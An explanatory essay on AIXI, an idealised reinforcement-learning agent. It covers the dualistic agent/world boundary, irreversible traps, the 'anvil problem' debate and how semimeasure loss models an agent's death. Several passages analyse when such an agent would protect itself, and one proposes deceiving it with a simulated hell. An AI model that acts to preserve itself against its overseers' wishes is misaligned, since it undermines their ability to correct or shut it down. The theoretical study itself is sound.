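# Self-Modelling and Survival in Reinforcement Learning Agents such as AIXI

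## What is AIXI, and where does it draw the line between itself and the world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, one that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could have produced with decision theory, the study of how to act on uncertain predictions. No machine can run AIXI, but it is useful as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best understood theoretical ceiling on machine intelligence, and compares the gap between AIXI and working systems to the gap between thermodynamics and a recipe for building an engine.

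AIXI's definition places the agent's own computation outside the world it acts on, so none of its hypotheses about the world describes that computation breaking down. This is a problem for any agent that has to run on a machine that can break. Two difficulties, which are easy to confuse, could keep such an agent from learning to avoid destroying itself. First, it may have no way to represent the possibility of harm to itself. Second, it can't try again after destroying itself, so it may never learn from experience in time. Solving one of these difficulties doesn't solve the other.

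### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network, its observations are camera and sensor data, and a human supervisor or a checking module supplies the reward.

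Two functions, a policy and an environment, describe the whole interaction between the agent and the world. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An environment maps each history, together with the action just taken, to probabilities for the next percept. The next percept may depend on any part of the history. This makes the setting much more general than the usual textbook one, the Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action.

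The agent's aim is to collect reward over the long run. Since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, a discount function γ gives each step a weight, and the weights have a finite total. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is then the expected reward still to come, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k\, r_k \;\Big|\; h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$$

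The most common choice is geometric discounting, where each reward is weighted by a fixed fraction γ of the weight on the one before. With γ = 0.99, all but 1 per cent of the weight falls within the next 459 steps, so the agent has reason to plan roughly that far ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) mentions that γ can be read as the agent's probability of surviving each cycle, in which case discounting by γ is the appropriate correction. This treats the risk of death as a constant that the agent's actions can't change.

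### Learning which world it is in

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to learn as well as plan. It starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of possible environments, each with a prior probability. After every percept it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the percept, then rescaling so that the total is 1. It predicts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

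A small example shows how the calculation works. A box has a lamp and two buttons. In world A, which has prior probability 0.75, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, and the lamp comes on green one time in five. In world B, with prior probability 0.25, the right button gives a reward of 1 and the left gives 0, and the lamp comes on green four times in five. Before the lamp lights, the left button is the better choice, with an expected reward of 0.75.

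The lamp comes on green. World A now scores 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and world B scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Dividing by their sum, 0.35, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.43 for A and 0.57 for B. This one observation has made B more probable than A, and an agent with one press remaining should press right.

If the agent has two presses, it learns from the first reward which world it is in, whichever button it tries. If it starts with the right button, then with probability 0.57 it earns 1 and then another 1. With probability 0.43 it earns 0, works out that it is in world A, switches to the left button and earns 1. The expected total is 1.57. Starting with the left button gives 1.43 by the same reasoning. A fixed plan to press right twice gives only 1.14. The difference between 1.57 and 1.14 comes entirely from the agent's ability to react to what it sees, which a good planner has to take into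 account in advance.

### The definition of AIXI

AIXI does this with every environment that a computer program can describe. Its prior weight for an environment ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. This is Occam's razor in numerical form. The weighted sum over the whole class is the universal mixture. (The class also admits environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, a technicality with consequences for the treatment of death.)

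For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, and leaving out the discount weights, AIXI's action at step t is:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big(r_t+\dots+r_m\big)\;\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal mixture, which gives the weighted probability of a complete run of percepts e, past and future, given a complete run of actions a. The past percepts are the ones the agent actually received, so an environment that made them improbable contributes little. This performs the Bayesian update without a separate step. The bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima then work backwards from the end of the agent's life, averaging over the last percept, choosing the best last action, and repeating this for each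 earlier percept and action back to the present. AIXI takes the first action of the best branching plan, receives a percept, and recalculates. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment.

AIXI has no separate rule for exploration. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries something uncertain when the information is likely to bring more reward later than it gives up by trying, as with the first button press above, and stops when that is no longer likely.

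AIXI is therefore Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in a stronger, universal sense, but Leike argues that no non-trivial result of that kind survives. The length of a program depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language, and some choices of machine produce a prior that keeps AIXI following a bad policy as long as that policy yields some reward. So AIXI's optimality is relative to its prior, which can be a poor one.

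### Where the line runs

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The agent does its thinking on its private tape, so nothing that happens in the environment can interfere with that thinking.

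Leike calls this the dualistic model. A dualistic agent's model places the agent's computation outside the environment, linked to it only by actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, which helps explain why the model is so common in AI research. It is false for a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the physical environment.

AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that such a player watches the screen and presses the buttons, but does not believe the game is simulating them. The character on the screen may burn or drown, but the player can still press the buttons. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) names this player Alexei and contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. Emmy is made of the same material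 as her surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can be changed by them. She is an embedded agent, which means her computation is part of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of belief. The standard agent has beliefs about environments, which may contain other agents but never itself, while an embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about universes that include it, so it has to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

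The dualism in AIXI's formula lies in the inner maxima, which make every future action the best one available at that point, in every branch and under every hypothesis about the environment. In the two-press example, the total of 1.57 for starting with the right button includes 0.43 from the branch in which the agent sees a zero and switches. That 0.43 counts in full because a maximum determines the second press. An environment, in AIXI's sense, is a function from actions to percepts. If the right button in world A also sends a surge through the computer on which the agent runs, the environment can represent the surge only as a change in percepts: the lamp goes dark, rewards stop, or both buttons have the same effect from then on. It cannot represent that the maximisation will no longer determine the second press.

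AIXI can represent a body. Arms, batteries and cameras are ordinary parts of environments, and a hypothesis in which a broken arm stops responding to commands is computable. But AIXI lacks a fuller self-model that represents its own computation and future choices as things in the world. Its only substitute is hypotheses about how its percepts would change. The well-known argument that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head depends on whether that substitute is good enough.

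### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

A second barrier is computability. AIXI considers only computable environments, and none of them contains a machine running AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class. AIXI therefore cannot come to believe that its environment contains such a machine.

AIXI cannot be computed because choosing an action requires weighing all the programs that could generate its environment, including those that run forever without producing another percept, and no general procedure can identify those programs. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's action that is sure to settle on the right one. Much of the difficulty comes from ties, since picking the better of two actions requires knowing whether their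 values are exactly equal. A program can make guesses that eventually settle on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, but there is no way to know when they have settled.

Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. Because of this gap, a world in which the percepts depend on a second AIXI's decisions is also outside the class. The theorems about AIXI's predictions assume that the true environment is in the class, so they don't cover such a world.

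The two barriers are separate. Closing the computability gap would allow AIXI's hypotheses to include AIXI itself, but it would not by itself change how AIXI plans, which is by taking the maximum over its actions at each future step. A chess program is computable, and its search still treats its future moves as the output of an undamaged search.

AIXItl is Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, with a limit t on computation time per cycle and a limit l on program length. It first searches all possible proofs up to a certain length and keeps each program no longer than l that it can prove never overestimates the value of its own policy under the universal mixture. Then, in every cycle, it runs each remaining program for at most t steps and carries out the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes time of the order of t · 2^l, on top of an enormous set-up time for the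 proofs. Measured by provable value estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates can be validated by a proof of the permitted length.

Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI in some sense as the limits grow. Leike states that it does not converge to AIXI, and objects that everything depends on choosing axioms that are neither too weak nor too strong. Either way, AIXItl is computable, and a computable world can contain it. But it still draws the line between agent and world where AIXI does, because each candidate program's value estimate assumes that the program will be followed to the horizon without interference.

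### Mistakes that no action can undo

A toy world has two states, a lit room where each step gives a reward of 1 and a dark room where each step gives 0. At each step, the agent can stay or go through the door between them. If the door opens from both sides, an agent that enters the dark room by mistake loses one reward and goes back. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value falls from 1 to 0.99. If the door locks behind it, its value falls to 0 and stays there.

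The dark room with the locked door is a trap: a set of situations, usually bad ones, from which no action leads back. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach every state again from every other, so that any mistake is reversible. (Leike reserves the word for a stricter condition, that every policy gets from each state to each other in finite expected time, and calls the looser one "weakly communicating". For survival the looser one is what counts.)

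Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are no traps, and the standard test beds make the assumption true. As Leike observes, an agent that loses an Atari game gets to play the same game again, so it has no strong reason to be careful. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the mistake. AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments with traps, which is realistic but means that no agent can be guaranteed to do well in all of them. Hutter shows this with two worlds in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to reward 1 forever and action 1 to reward 0 forever; in the other, the roles are swapped. An agent that does not know beforehand which world it is in must either fail completely in one of them or gamble.

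In that example, the agent lacks evidence, and the only experiment that would provide it is irrevocable. Nothing in the example affects the agent's computation, and AIXI can represent both worlds because both are in its class. Leike proves that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth if the true environment is in the class, but this guarantee doesn't help here because it doesn't cover actions that AIXI never takes. An agent that has always stayed in the lit room may predict the lit room very well without having any useful predictions about the door.

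Hutter described a practical version of this in a short 2003 remark on "mortal embodied agents". A robot that earns reward for doing its task has a reason to keep itself in repair, since a malfunctioning robot earns less. But it may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop for good before it can learn about recharging. Hutter concluded that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes and children have years of protection.

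## Why would AIXI be expected to drop an anvil on its own head?

Hutter's robot stops for good because it has not yet learned what an empty battery does. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a harsher claim about AIXI, that it will destroy itself because of how it is defined, not because it lacks experience. Fox's wiki page *Anvil Problem* traces the claim to a comment Yudkowsky left on 15 March 2008 under his blog post *Qualitatively Confused*. When a reader remarked that anyone with enough computing time could build a working AI from AIXItl, Yudkowsky answered that both AIXItl and AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". They would be testing some hypothesis on which the anvil brings reward, and would see no danger in the test because they cannot conceive that an event in the outside world "could change the computational structure of their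 own operations".

The reader replied that they already knew the problem from one of Yudkowsky's posts elsewhere, so the idea is probably older than the comment.

Yudkowsky also wrote that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent can always recover what it loses. Some theorems about how well agents like AIXI perform do need such an assumption, but AIXI's definition does not, and its hypothesis class includes worlds with traps, where some losses are permanent. Any flaw in how AIXI reasons about anvils therefore doesn't come from a built-in belief that every mistake is reversible.

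In a 2012 book chapter, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox described a milder form of the "Anvil problem", in which AIXI would not care if an anvil was about to fall on it. Fox attributes this to AIXI's definition, which has the agent choosing the best action at every step up to its horizon, even after its hardware has predictably been destroyed.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is a much longer defence of the argument, written as a dialogue between two characters. Rob B speaks for Yudkowsky and Bensinger. Xia, an invented enthusiast, defends AIXI and proposes a series of repairs. Several of the better replies came from readers in the comments. Bensinger calls dualistic agents "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

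### Three claims in one anvil

The anvil story combines three claims. The first, about representation, is that no hypothesis in AIXI's class describes AIXI's destruction. The second, about evidence, is that even if such a hypothesis were available, AIXI would not come to believe it before the anvil landed. The third, about behaviour, is that AIXI would pick up the anvil and let go out of curiosity.

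People tend to argue for one of these claims and conclude another, but one can easily be true without the other. A chess program has no representation of its power cable, yet it never unplugs itself because none of its moves affects the cable. Someone gathering mushrooms may know that poison kills and still eat a poisonous one because they lack evidence about that mushroom. And an agent that believed it was indestructible might never touch an anvil because it was earning good rewards doing something else.

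### A sensor pointed at its own memory

Xia first argues that AIXI can represent itself without trouble and merely lacks data. Hutter's equations don't restrict what the designers feed into the input, so they could add a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and prints a 0 or a 1 to the input tape according to the state of each. With a camera to observe its body and the scanner to observe its circuits, AIXItl would learn how its body and circuits are related, and Xia sees nothing more that a self-model could contain.

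Rob B answers that AIXItl could predict the scanner's output perfectly and still fail to account for damage to itself. Its formula treats every future action as the result of an intact calculation on an intact memory. The scanner's output can't change that, because it is only one more percept for the same calculation to process.

The box with the lamp and two buttons illustrates the gap. The lamp is green, so world B has probability 0.57, and AIXI plans to use its one remaining press on the right button. Someone now offers it a reward of 0.1 for letting a magnet erase the part of its memory that holds the lamp's colour. Without that record, the machine will fall back on its prior and press left. Suppose AIXI's only hypotheses are worlds A and B, each with a scanner added. It can predict that the scanned cells will read zero afterwards. But it plans the last press as the best one given its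 whole history, including the green lamp, so it values the deal at 0.1 + 0.57 = 0.67 and accepts. The deal is actually worth 0.1 + 0.43 = 0.53, which is less than the 0.57 it would expect from refusing.

V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, objected that AIXI's class is much richer than two worlds. In some of its programs, nothing AIXI does after a certain action has any effect, and a subroutine controls its body instead. In the box, one such program describes a world where, once the magnet has passed, the left button goes down whatever AIXI chooses. An AIXI that believed this program would value the deal at 0.53 and refuse it. It would refuse for the wrong reason, because it would expect its hand to stop obeying its choices, when in fact the hand will obey and the choice will be different. But the percepts and the right decision are the same in either case.

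This rescue largely works for outright destruction, because a crushed computer does nothing, and "from now on nothing I choose has any effect" is about as simple as a subroutine can be. Partial damage is harder to model. A machine that has lost one memory but otherwise goes on computing AIXI is still uncomputable, so no program in AIXI's class models it exactly. V_V thought that AIXI would make do with a weighted mixture of computable approximations to the damaged machine, and was not sure that the problem was severe. Still, it's odd that the argument is named after the anvil, since death is the kind of damage that a dualistic agent can most easily describe from outside, while a subtle rewrite of its code is among the hardest.

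Bensinger kept the claim about representation but narrowed it. In a reply to another reader he wrote that "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis". An indexical hypothesis is one about which thing in the world is oneself. AIXI has a fixed rule that its percepts are whatever the environment program writes on the output tape. It has no way to represent which physical object is doing the perceiving, or what would happen to the perceiving if that object changed.

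That limitation is real, but it matters for the anvil only if it changes what AIXI expects to receive afterwards. Here Bensinger changed his argument. He accepted that AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs that simulate experts on AIXI, who could tell it how to look after its hardware, but he thought these hypotheses were unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability.

### Why an ending looks like a complicated hypothesis

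Xia suggests adding death to AIXI's hypothesis class by hand, by letting environment programs print a third symbol, 2, that means death. Rob B points out that the label changes nothing, since AIXI would predict a 2 like any other symbol and then predict the 0s and 1s that come after it. Xia therefore excludes every hypothesis in which anything but death follows death, but notes that one might then as well admit programs that halt. A halting program is a fair description of what an anvil does, since it stops supplying the agent with experiences.

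AIXI's hypothesis class now includes death, so the dispute is over how probable AIXI would find it. Rob B argues that AIXI would find death less probable than survival. Any program that reproduces AIXI's history so far and then halts, or prints death for ever, contains a rule that makes it stop. Without that rule, the program is shorter, reproduces the same history and carries on. AIXI's prior favours the shorter program, and the history cannot correct this preference because both programs predicted it equally well.

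How much prior weight a program loses by including a stopping rule depends on how much information the rule requires. Specifying one unremarkable step among the first million takes about 20 bits, which divides the program's prior weight by about a million. The ratio between its weight and that of the program without a stopping rule then stays the same until the anvil lands, when it is too late to matter. Rob B compares predicting an ending to seeing 6, 4, 2 and expecting PINEAPPLE, after only ever having seen numbers. He also asks the reader to imagine getting freak burns and cuts while making toast one morning, and then to estimate how likely it is that one more attempt will end the universe.

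Rob B uses the same reasoning to answer Xia's best general point, that AIXI eventually does as well as any program in its class. Xia says that if embedded reasoners predict better, AIXI will come to imitate one, and that a large enough AIXItl contains a copy of Bensinger thinking about AIXItl. Rob B replies that AIXI favors a program only for predicting percepts better than rival programs do. The simulated Bensinger's predictions differ from a simpler mimic's only about what happens after the anvil falls, so no earlier percept can test the difference.

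Two commenters, Cyan and itaibn0, debated the weak point of this argument, which is whether the programs with false views about death are the shorter ones. Cyan doubted that they are. As AIXI learns how the world works, it rules out most programs that break the laws of physics. A program that follows those laws everywhere else but has AIXI's experiences continue after its computer is crushed must treat that computer as an exception, which makes the program longer. Itaibn0 replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight already treats the computer as special, because the program has to output the percepts that arrive there.

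Both remarks seem right, and together they suggest a better comparison than the one in the dialogue. A program could simulate physics, with a pointer to the wire that feeds AIXI's input, and print whatever is on that wire. Once the simulated anvil has crushed the simulated computer, the wire carries nothing, and the program prints a blank without needing a stopping rule. It would need extra code to keep printing scenes from the laboratory, so on this picture the hypothesis that AIXI is immortal requires the longer program.

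Nobody in the exchange calculated which picture is closer to the truth. The answer depends on whether AIXI has seen enough of the world for a two-part program to be its shortest good explanation, and on how that program finds its percepts. It also depends on the reference machine. Leike's result that a bad choice of machine can ruin AIXI's prior is a reason not to claim that a halting rule adds many bits, or few, to a program in general. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on embeddedness failures, commented years later that standard AIXI already allows for histories that end, because some programs run forever without printing anything more.

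Xia also gives a reply that doesn't depend on halting. If a Solomonoff predictor sees the numbers 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading predictions will be 2 followed by zeros forever. Rob B objects that sliding down to zero is much milder than the end of all experience. Xia answers that if AIXI expects zero reward forever after the anvil falls, it will avoid the anvil, whether or not it has the concept of death.

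AIXI seems able to represent its own death as an endless run of zeros. That sequence is computable, so AIXI can predict it, and the prediction would affect AIXI's choices as fear of death should. Rob B in effect accepts this but doubts that AIXI's experience would lead it to make that prediction. By the time AIXI reaches the cliff or the anvil, he says, it has a long and complicated history in which every run of zeros has ended in a 1 and every punishment has stopped. The simplest program that fits this history is very unlikely to predict permanent zeros at just that moment. An anvil also gives no advance warning, unlike a battery with a gauge that counts down as it drains.

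The remaining repairs in the dialogue try to make AIXI fear death without basing that fear on the truth. Xia observes that AIXI ignores all reward beyond its horizon, which might serve as a kind of mortality, but the programmer fixes the horizon in advance and the anvil could fall before then. Deleting every hypothesis in which reward continues after signs of imminent death would work, but someone would have to list every sequence of camera images that precedes a death. The last idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body fails. Rob B thinks this false belief would either generalize and make AIXI avoid harmless things, or stay so narrow that AIXI could dismiss the hell as something humans once did to it in a laboratory. I don't see a good answer from Xia, but the objection applies only to repairs that rely on deception.

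### What the loss of another machine can teach

People learn about death by watching it happen to others and concluding that they are the same sort of thing. Rob B argues that AIXI cannot take this step. He thinks of himself as one mind among many, so he can learn from someone else's brain damage about a class of minds that includes his own. AIXI's hypothesis class does not include AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. AIXItl's does not include AIXItl, which exceeds the limits on length and time that it sets for the programs it considers. Two copies of either agent that met could therefore never fully understand each other, and neither could reason directly from the other's computations to its own.

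A commenter called matheist suggested a way around this: if the identical machines first studied themselves in mirrors through cameras and were then put in a room together, they might recognise one another to some extent. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that a machine learns nothing about death from watching its twin's destruction, since its own input continues, and that a full model of the twin wouldn't fit in its hypothesis class. Matheist then proposed a stronger version in which each AIXItl also has a socket through which it can read the others' observations and rewards. In time, the simplest program that accounts for both what a machine reads from the others and what it receives itself may compute the two in the same way. If an anvil then destroyed one machine and the others plugged in and read garbage, each should conclude that it should avoid anvils.

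The first half of cromulented's objection would also imply that humans can't learn about their own deaths from watching others die, since no human witness has had their own experience stop either. The second half is true, but the inference doesn't require predicting what a working AIXItl will do next. That may take a computation as large as AIXItl, while predicting what a flattened one will do takes almost none. The size barrier would matter a great deal if the machine had to predict how an upgrade would affect its twin, but it matters much less for an anvil.

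Itaibn0 proposed a neater case without twins. One AIXI runs on several machines in different cities. The machines share their data, so they form one agent with a single history. When a machine is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It can discover this by experiment, since it can lose a machine or two and go on learning. Would such an agent be irrational about losing all of them?

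A numerical example shows how this case supplies what Rob B said an ordinary history lacks. If ten machines each bring in a tenth of the reward, and the agent loses them one by one, its reward per step falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The decline is linear, like Xia's 12, 10, 8, 6, and its simple continuation reaches zero when the last machine is lost. The agent can therefore forecast its reward correctly without understanding that the last loss differs in kind from the others.

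The agent would learn that destroying a certain building in New York makes its view of the city go black and its motors there stop working. A reader called lmm still asked why it should care, and how it would tell its own machines from helpful allies. Itaibn0 replied that even an embedded agent would have no reason to care about losing machines unless the loss set back its goals, and that the agent's own machines, unlike an ally's, respond to its output in fine detail.

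The case has two limits. Itaibn0 set aside the possibility of cut cables, which would leave several agents in place of one, with no obvious account of what each should expect. The lesson also depends on having spare machines. An AIXI with a single computer cannot lose that computer in stages, and the anvil would hit its only computer.

### AIXI's fault, or every learner's?

V_V's main objection was that the anvil problem has little to do with self-models. Any agent that learns by trial and error in a non-ergodic world can make a fatal mistake before it has the evidence to avoid it, whether or not its model includes itself. Unless the model is already accurate, in which case there is nothing to learn, the agent may be wrong about anvils. V_V thought that humans cope through inborn knowledge and teaching, and that something similar could in principle work for AIXI.

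Cyan made the same point from experience. Rob Bensinger had cited the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that embedded reasoning works. Cyan replied that "exactly that kind of mistake" would long since have maimed or killed Cyan's children if their parents hadn't taken precautions and kept watch. Bensinger agreed that an agent might need both the right architecture and plenty of representative data to reason well about changes to itself.

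Bensinger would not accept that the two kinds of failure are the same. One agent drops the anvil because it is new and has never seen anything dangerous happen, while another drops it because it started with a distorted prior. AIXI is supposed to be the ideal that makes only mistakes of ignorance, but Bensinger argues that a physical AIXI would also make mistakes of bias. The distinction matters in practice because a learner can reduce its own ignorance but may have no way to notice a bias in the standards it uses to judge evidence.

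This is the best part of Bensinger's case, and it can be tested by giving the agent more and more data and seeing whether the mistake goes away. Bensinger wrote that if AIXI begins without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one, then his criticism is very wrong, and that the key question is "whether AIXI ever grows up into a consistently rational agent". In the case of the ten machines, it seems to become rational, at least about anvils. Hutter apparently expects the same of an ordinary robot. According to Wyeth, who discussed the problem with him, Hutter thinks the anvil will not matter in practice, since an agent that watches itself act through its own camera will form a model of its hardware.

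But V_V's objection doesn't rule out a particular problem with AIXI, because some learners may be more prone to fatal mistakes than others, even if all are at risk. Two agents with the same history can differ in how readily they infer "an anvil would end my rewards" from "anvils break machines". If AIXI's prior made this inference unusually difficult, that would be a defect beyond the risk all learners face. Whether it does is the question about program lengths that the dialogue left open.

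### What is left of the anvil

The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction is true in a narrow sense, because AIXI cannot represent a change in how it will choose actions. It can represent a body that no longer responds and a reward that stays at zero, which is enough for it to avoid an anvil. Whether it can also represent its percepts ending, rather than continuing forever as blanks, depends on how AIXI's definition treats environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1 and what value the definition gives to a history that stops.

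AIXI could learn to expect its own destruction in both the ten-machines and countdown-to-zero examples, so the claim that it never could is false. But when it has one computer and no warning, nothing guarantees that it will learn in time. The same is true of any agent without prior knowledge or a guardian. Showing that AIXI is worse placed than other learners would require comparing the weights its prior gives to endings and continuations.

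Yudkowsky's original prediction, that AIXI will eventually drop the anvil, has the least support. Rob B suggests that AIXI may suspect there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and that a good Bayesian tests a promising suspicion. But a good Bayesian tests it only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.5 per step in its laboratory and gives probability p to the hypothesis that smashing its head would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it expects the smash otherwise to end all reward, it will drop the anvil only if p is above one half. If it expects to lose only one step's reward when the experiment fails, then with a discount factor of 0.99 a p of about 1 per cent is enough.

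So Yudkowsky was right to connect the two: a false belief in its own resilience would make AIXI far more willing to experiment, but it wouldn't make the experiment certain. For a program in which dropping the anvil brings riches, there is another of about the same length in which it brings ruin, or in which leaving the anvil alone brings the riches. Nothing in the dialogue shows that the first program should get a probability of even 1 per cent. As the commenter Houshalter pointed out, AIXI doesn't necessarily drop the anvil; it just doesn't believe that its input can ever stop. "At some point" is a prediction about how long an agent keeps experimenting, and AIXI has no rule that makes it try everything once.

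## Can AIXI assign a probability to its own death?

AIXI can represent the possibility that its percepts will end, because its hypothesis class includes semimeasures, which are environments whose probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. In an ordinary probability measure, they add up to exactly 1. The definition of a semimeasure does not settle what the missing probability represents or how much value AIXI expects to lose if its percepts stop.

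### Programs that fall silent

The programs in AIXI's class need not keep printing percepts. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* explains that a program may halt or run forever without further output.

Suppose that, after some history, only three hypotheses have any weight left. One, with probability 0.5, predicts that the next reward will be 1. Another, with probability 0.3, predicts a reward of 0.2. The last, with probability 0.2, is a program stuck in a loop that will never print again. AIXI's mixture therefore gives 0.5 to the reward of 1 and 0.3 to the reward of 0.2, and the other 0.2 goes to no percept at all. That shortfall is the semimeasure loss. For an environment ν, after a history h and an action a, it is

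$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next percepts e. AIXI's own loss is the average of its hypotheses' losses, weighted by their current probabilities.

No general procedure can identify the programs that stop printing, so they can't simply be thrown out. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a short argument that this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose a computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. A program could run that predictor at each step and print a bit that the predictor rated no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would never learn it, so no such predictor exists. Solomonoff's theory, in the rigorous form that Levin later gave it, uses a larger class that includes programs that may stop printing. A mechanical procedure can list every member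 of this larger class, whereas none can list exactly the programs that always keep printing.

Semimeasures entered the theory because of a computability problem, not to describe mortality, so interpreting the semimeasure loss as a probability of death requires a separate argument.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death at step t as the environment's failure to produce a percept at that step. A policy can only act on histories that end with a percept, so if the environment doesn't return one, the agent never acts again. The probability of death at step t is the semimeasure loss at that step. This definition is very general, because for any pattern of death probabilities there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

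They compare this with another natural definition, in which a dead agent is in a "death-state", a trap where it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. Any environment μ can be converted into an environment μ′ that has a death-state in place of the loss. μ′ has one extra percept, with a reward of 0. The probability of this percept at each step is the loss of μ at that step, and once it appears it repeats forever. All other percepts keep their probabilities, so the total is now 1. Meulemans and colleagues use the same construction without mentioning death, treating a semimeasure as a probability distribution over finite and infinite strings and assigning the missing probability to a symbol outside the alphabet.

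Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in μ and in μ′. Futures without the death-percept have the same rewards and probabilities in both environments. Futures with it add terms to the policy's value in μ′, but each added term is zero because its reward is 0. In the example with three hypotheses, with one step left, the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56 in μ, and the same sum plus 0.2 × 0 in μ′.

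A reward-maximising agent therefore values the end of its percept stream exactly as much as an endless run of zero rewards. Rob B's objection that a slide to zero is milder than the end of all experience doesn't hold for AIXI's choices, though the two hypotheses may still have different prior weights.

The theorem depends on counting the rewards the agent receives before the environment ends. Hutter's original definition of value weights the total reward of a run by the probability that the run is complete, so a run that ends early counts for nothing. Leike and Hutter say that this definition "conditions on surviving forever" and give an example. One action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Another gives 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition values the first action at 0, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter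 replace it with a recursive definition, in which the value of a history is the next reward plus the value of whatever follows, if anything does. Martin and colleagues use the recursive definition in their equivalence theorem.

### Why the reward scale matters

Death has a value of 0 for AIXI because a missing percept adds nothing to the sum that defines value, not because AIXI's specification assigns that number to death. Whether 0 is a good or bad result depends on the value of the alternatives. Martin and colleagues examine this for an agent that already knows its environment, so learning plays no part. They assume the agent always has at least one action with a nonzero value.

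If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action is worth more. If all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action whenever one is available, because 0 is then the highest value it can get.

Both results concern certain death, but the same arithmetic governs risks. Take a discount factor of 0.9, and scale values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. A safe action pays 0.4 at every step, so choosing it forever is worth 0.4. A risky action pays 0.5, but each time the agent chooses it there is a probability of 0.1 that the stream ends before the reward arrives. The value V of always choosing the risky action satisfies

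$$V=0.9\,\big(0.1\times 0.5+0.9\,V\big)$$

The 0.9 outside the brackets is the chance of surviving the step. Inside them, 0.1 is the scaled weight of the present reward and 0.9 is the weight of all later rewards. The solution is V = 0.045/0.19, or about 0.237, so the agent refuses the risk.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe action gives a reward of −0.6 and has a value of −0.6. The risky action gives a reward of −0.5, and the same equation puts its value at about −0.237, so the agent now prefers it. The dangers are unchanged, and the risky action's reward is still 0.1 higher than the safe one's. The preference changes because an ended stream still has a value of 0, which was lower than any reward the agent could receive before the subtraction and is now higher.

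The preference changes well before any reward becomes negative. Subtracting 0.31 leaves rewards of 0.09 and 0.19, which makes both actions worth exactly 0.09. If the designer subtracts slightly more, the agent takes the risk, though it would still never choose certain death.

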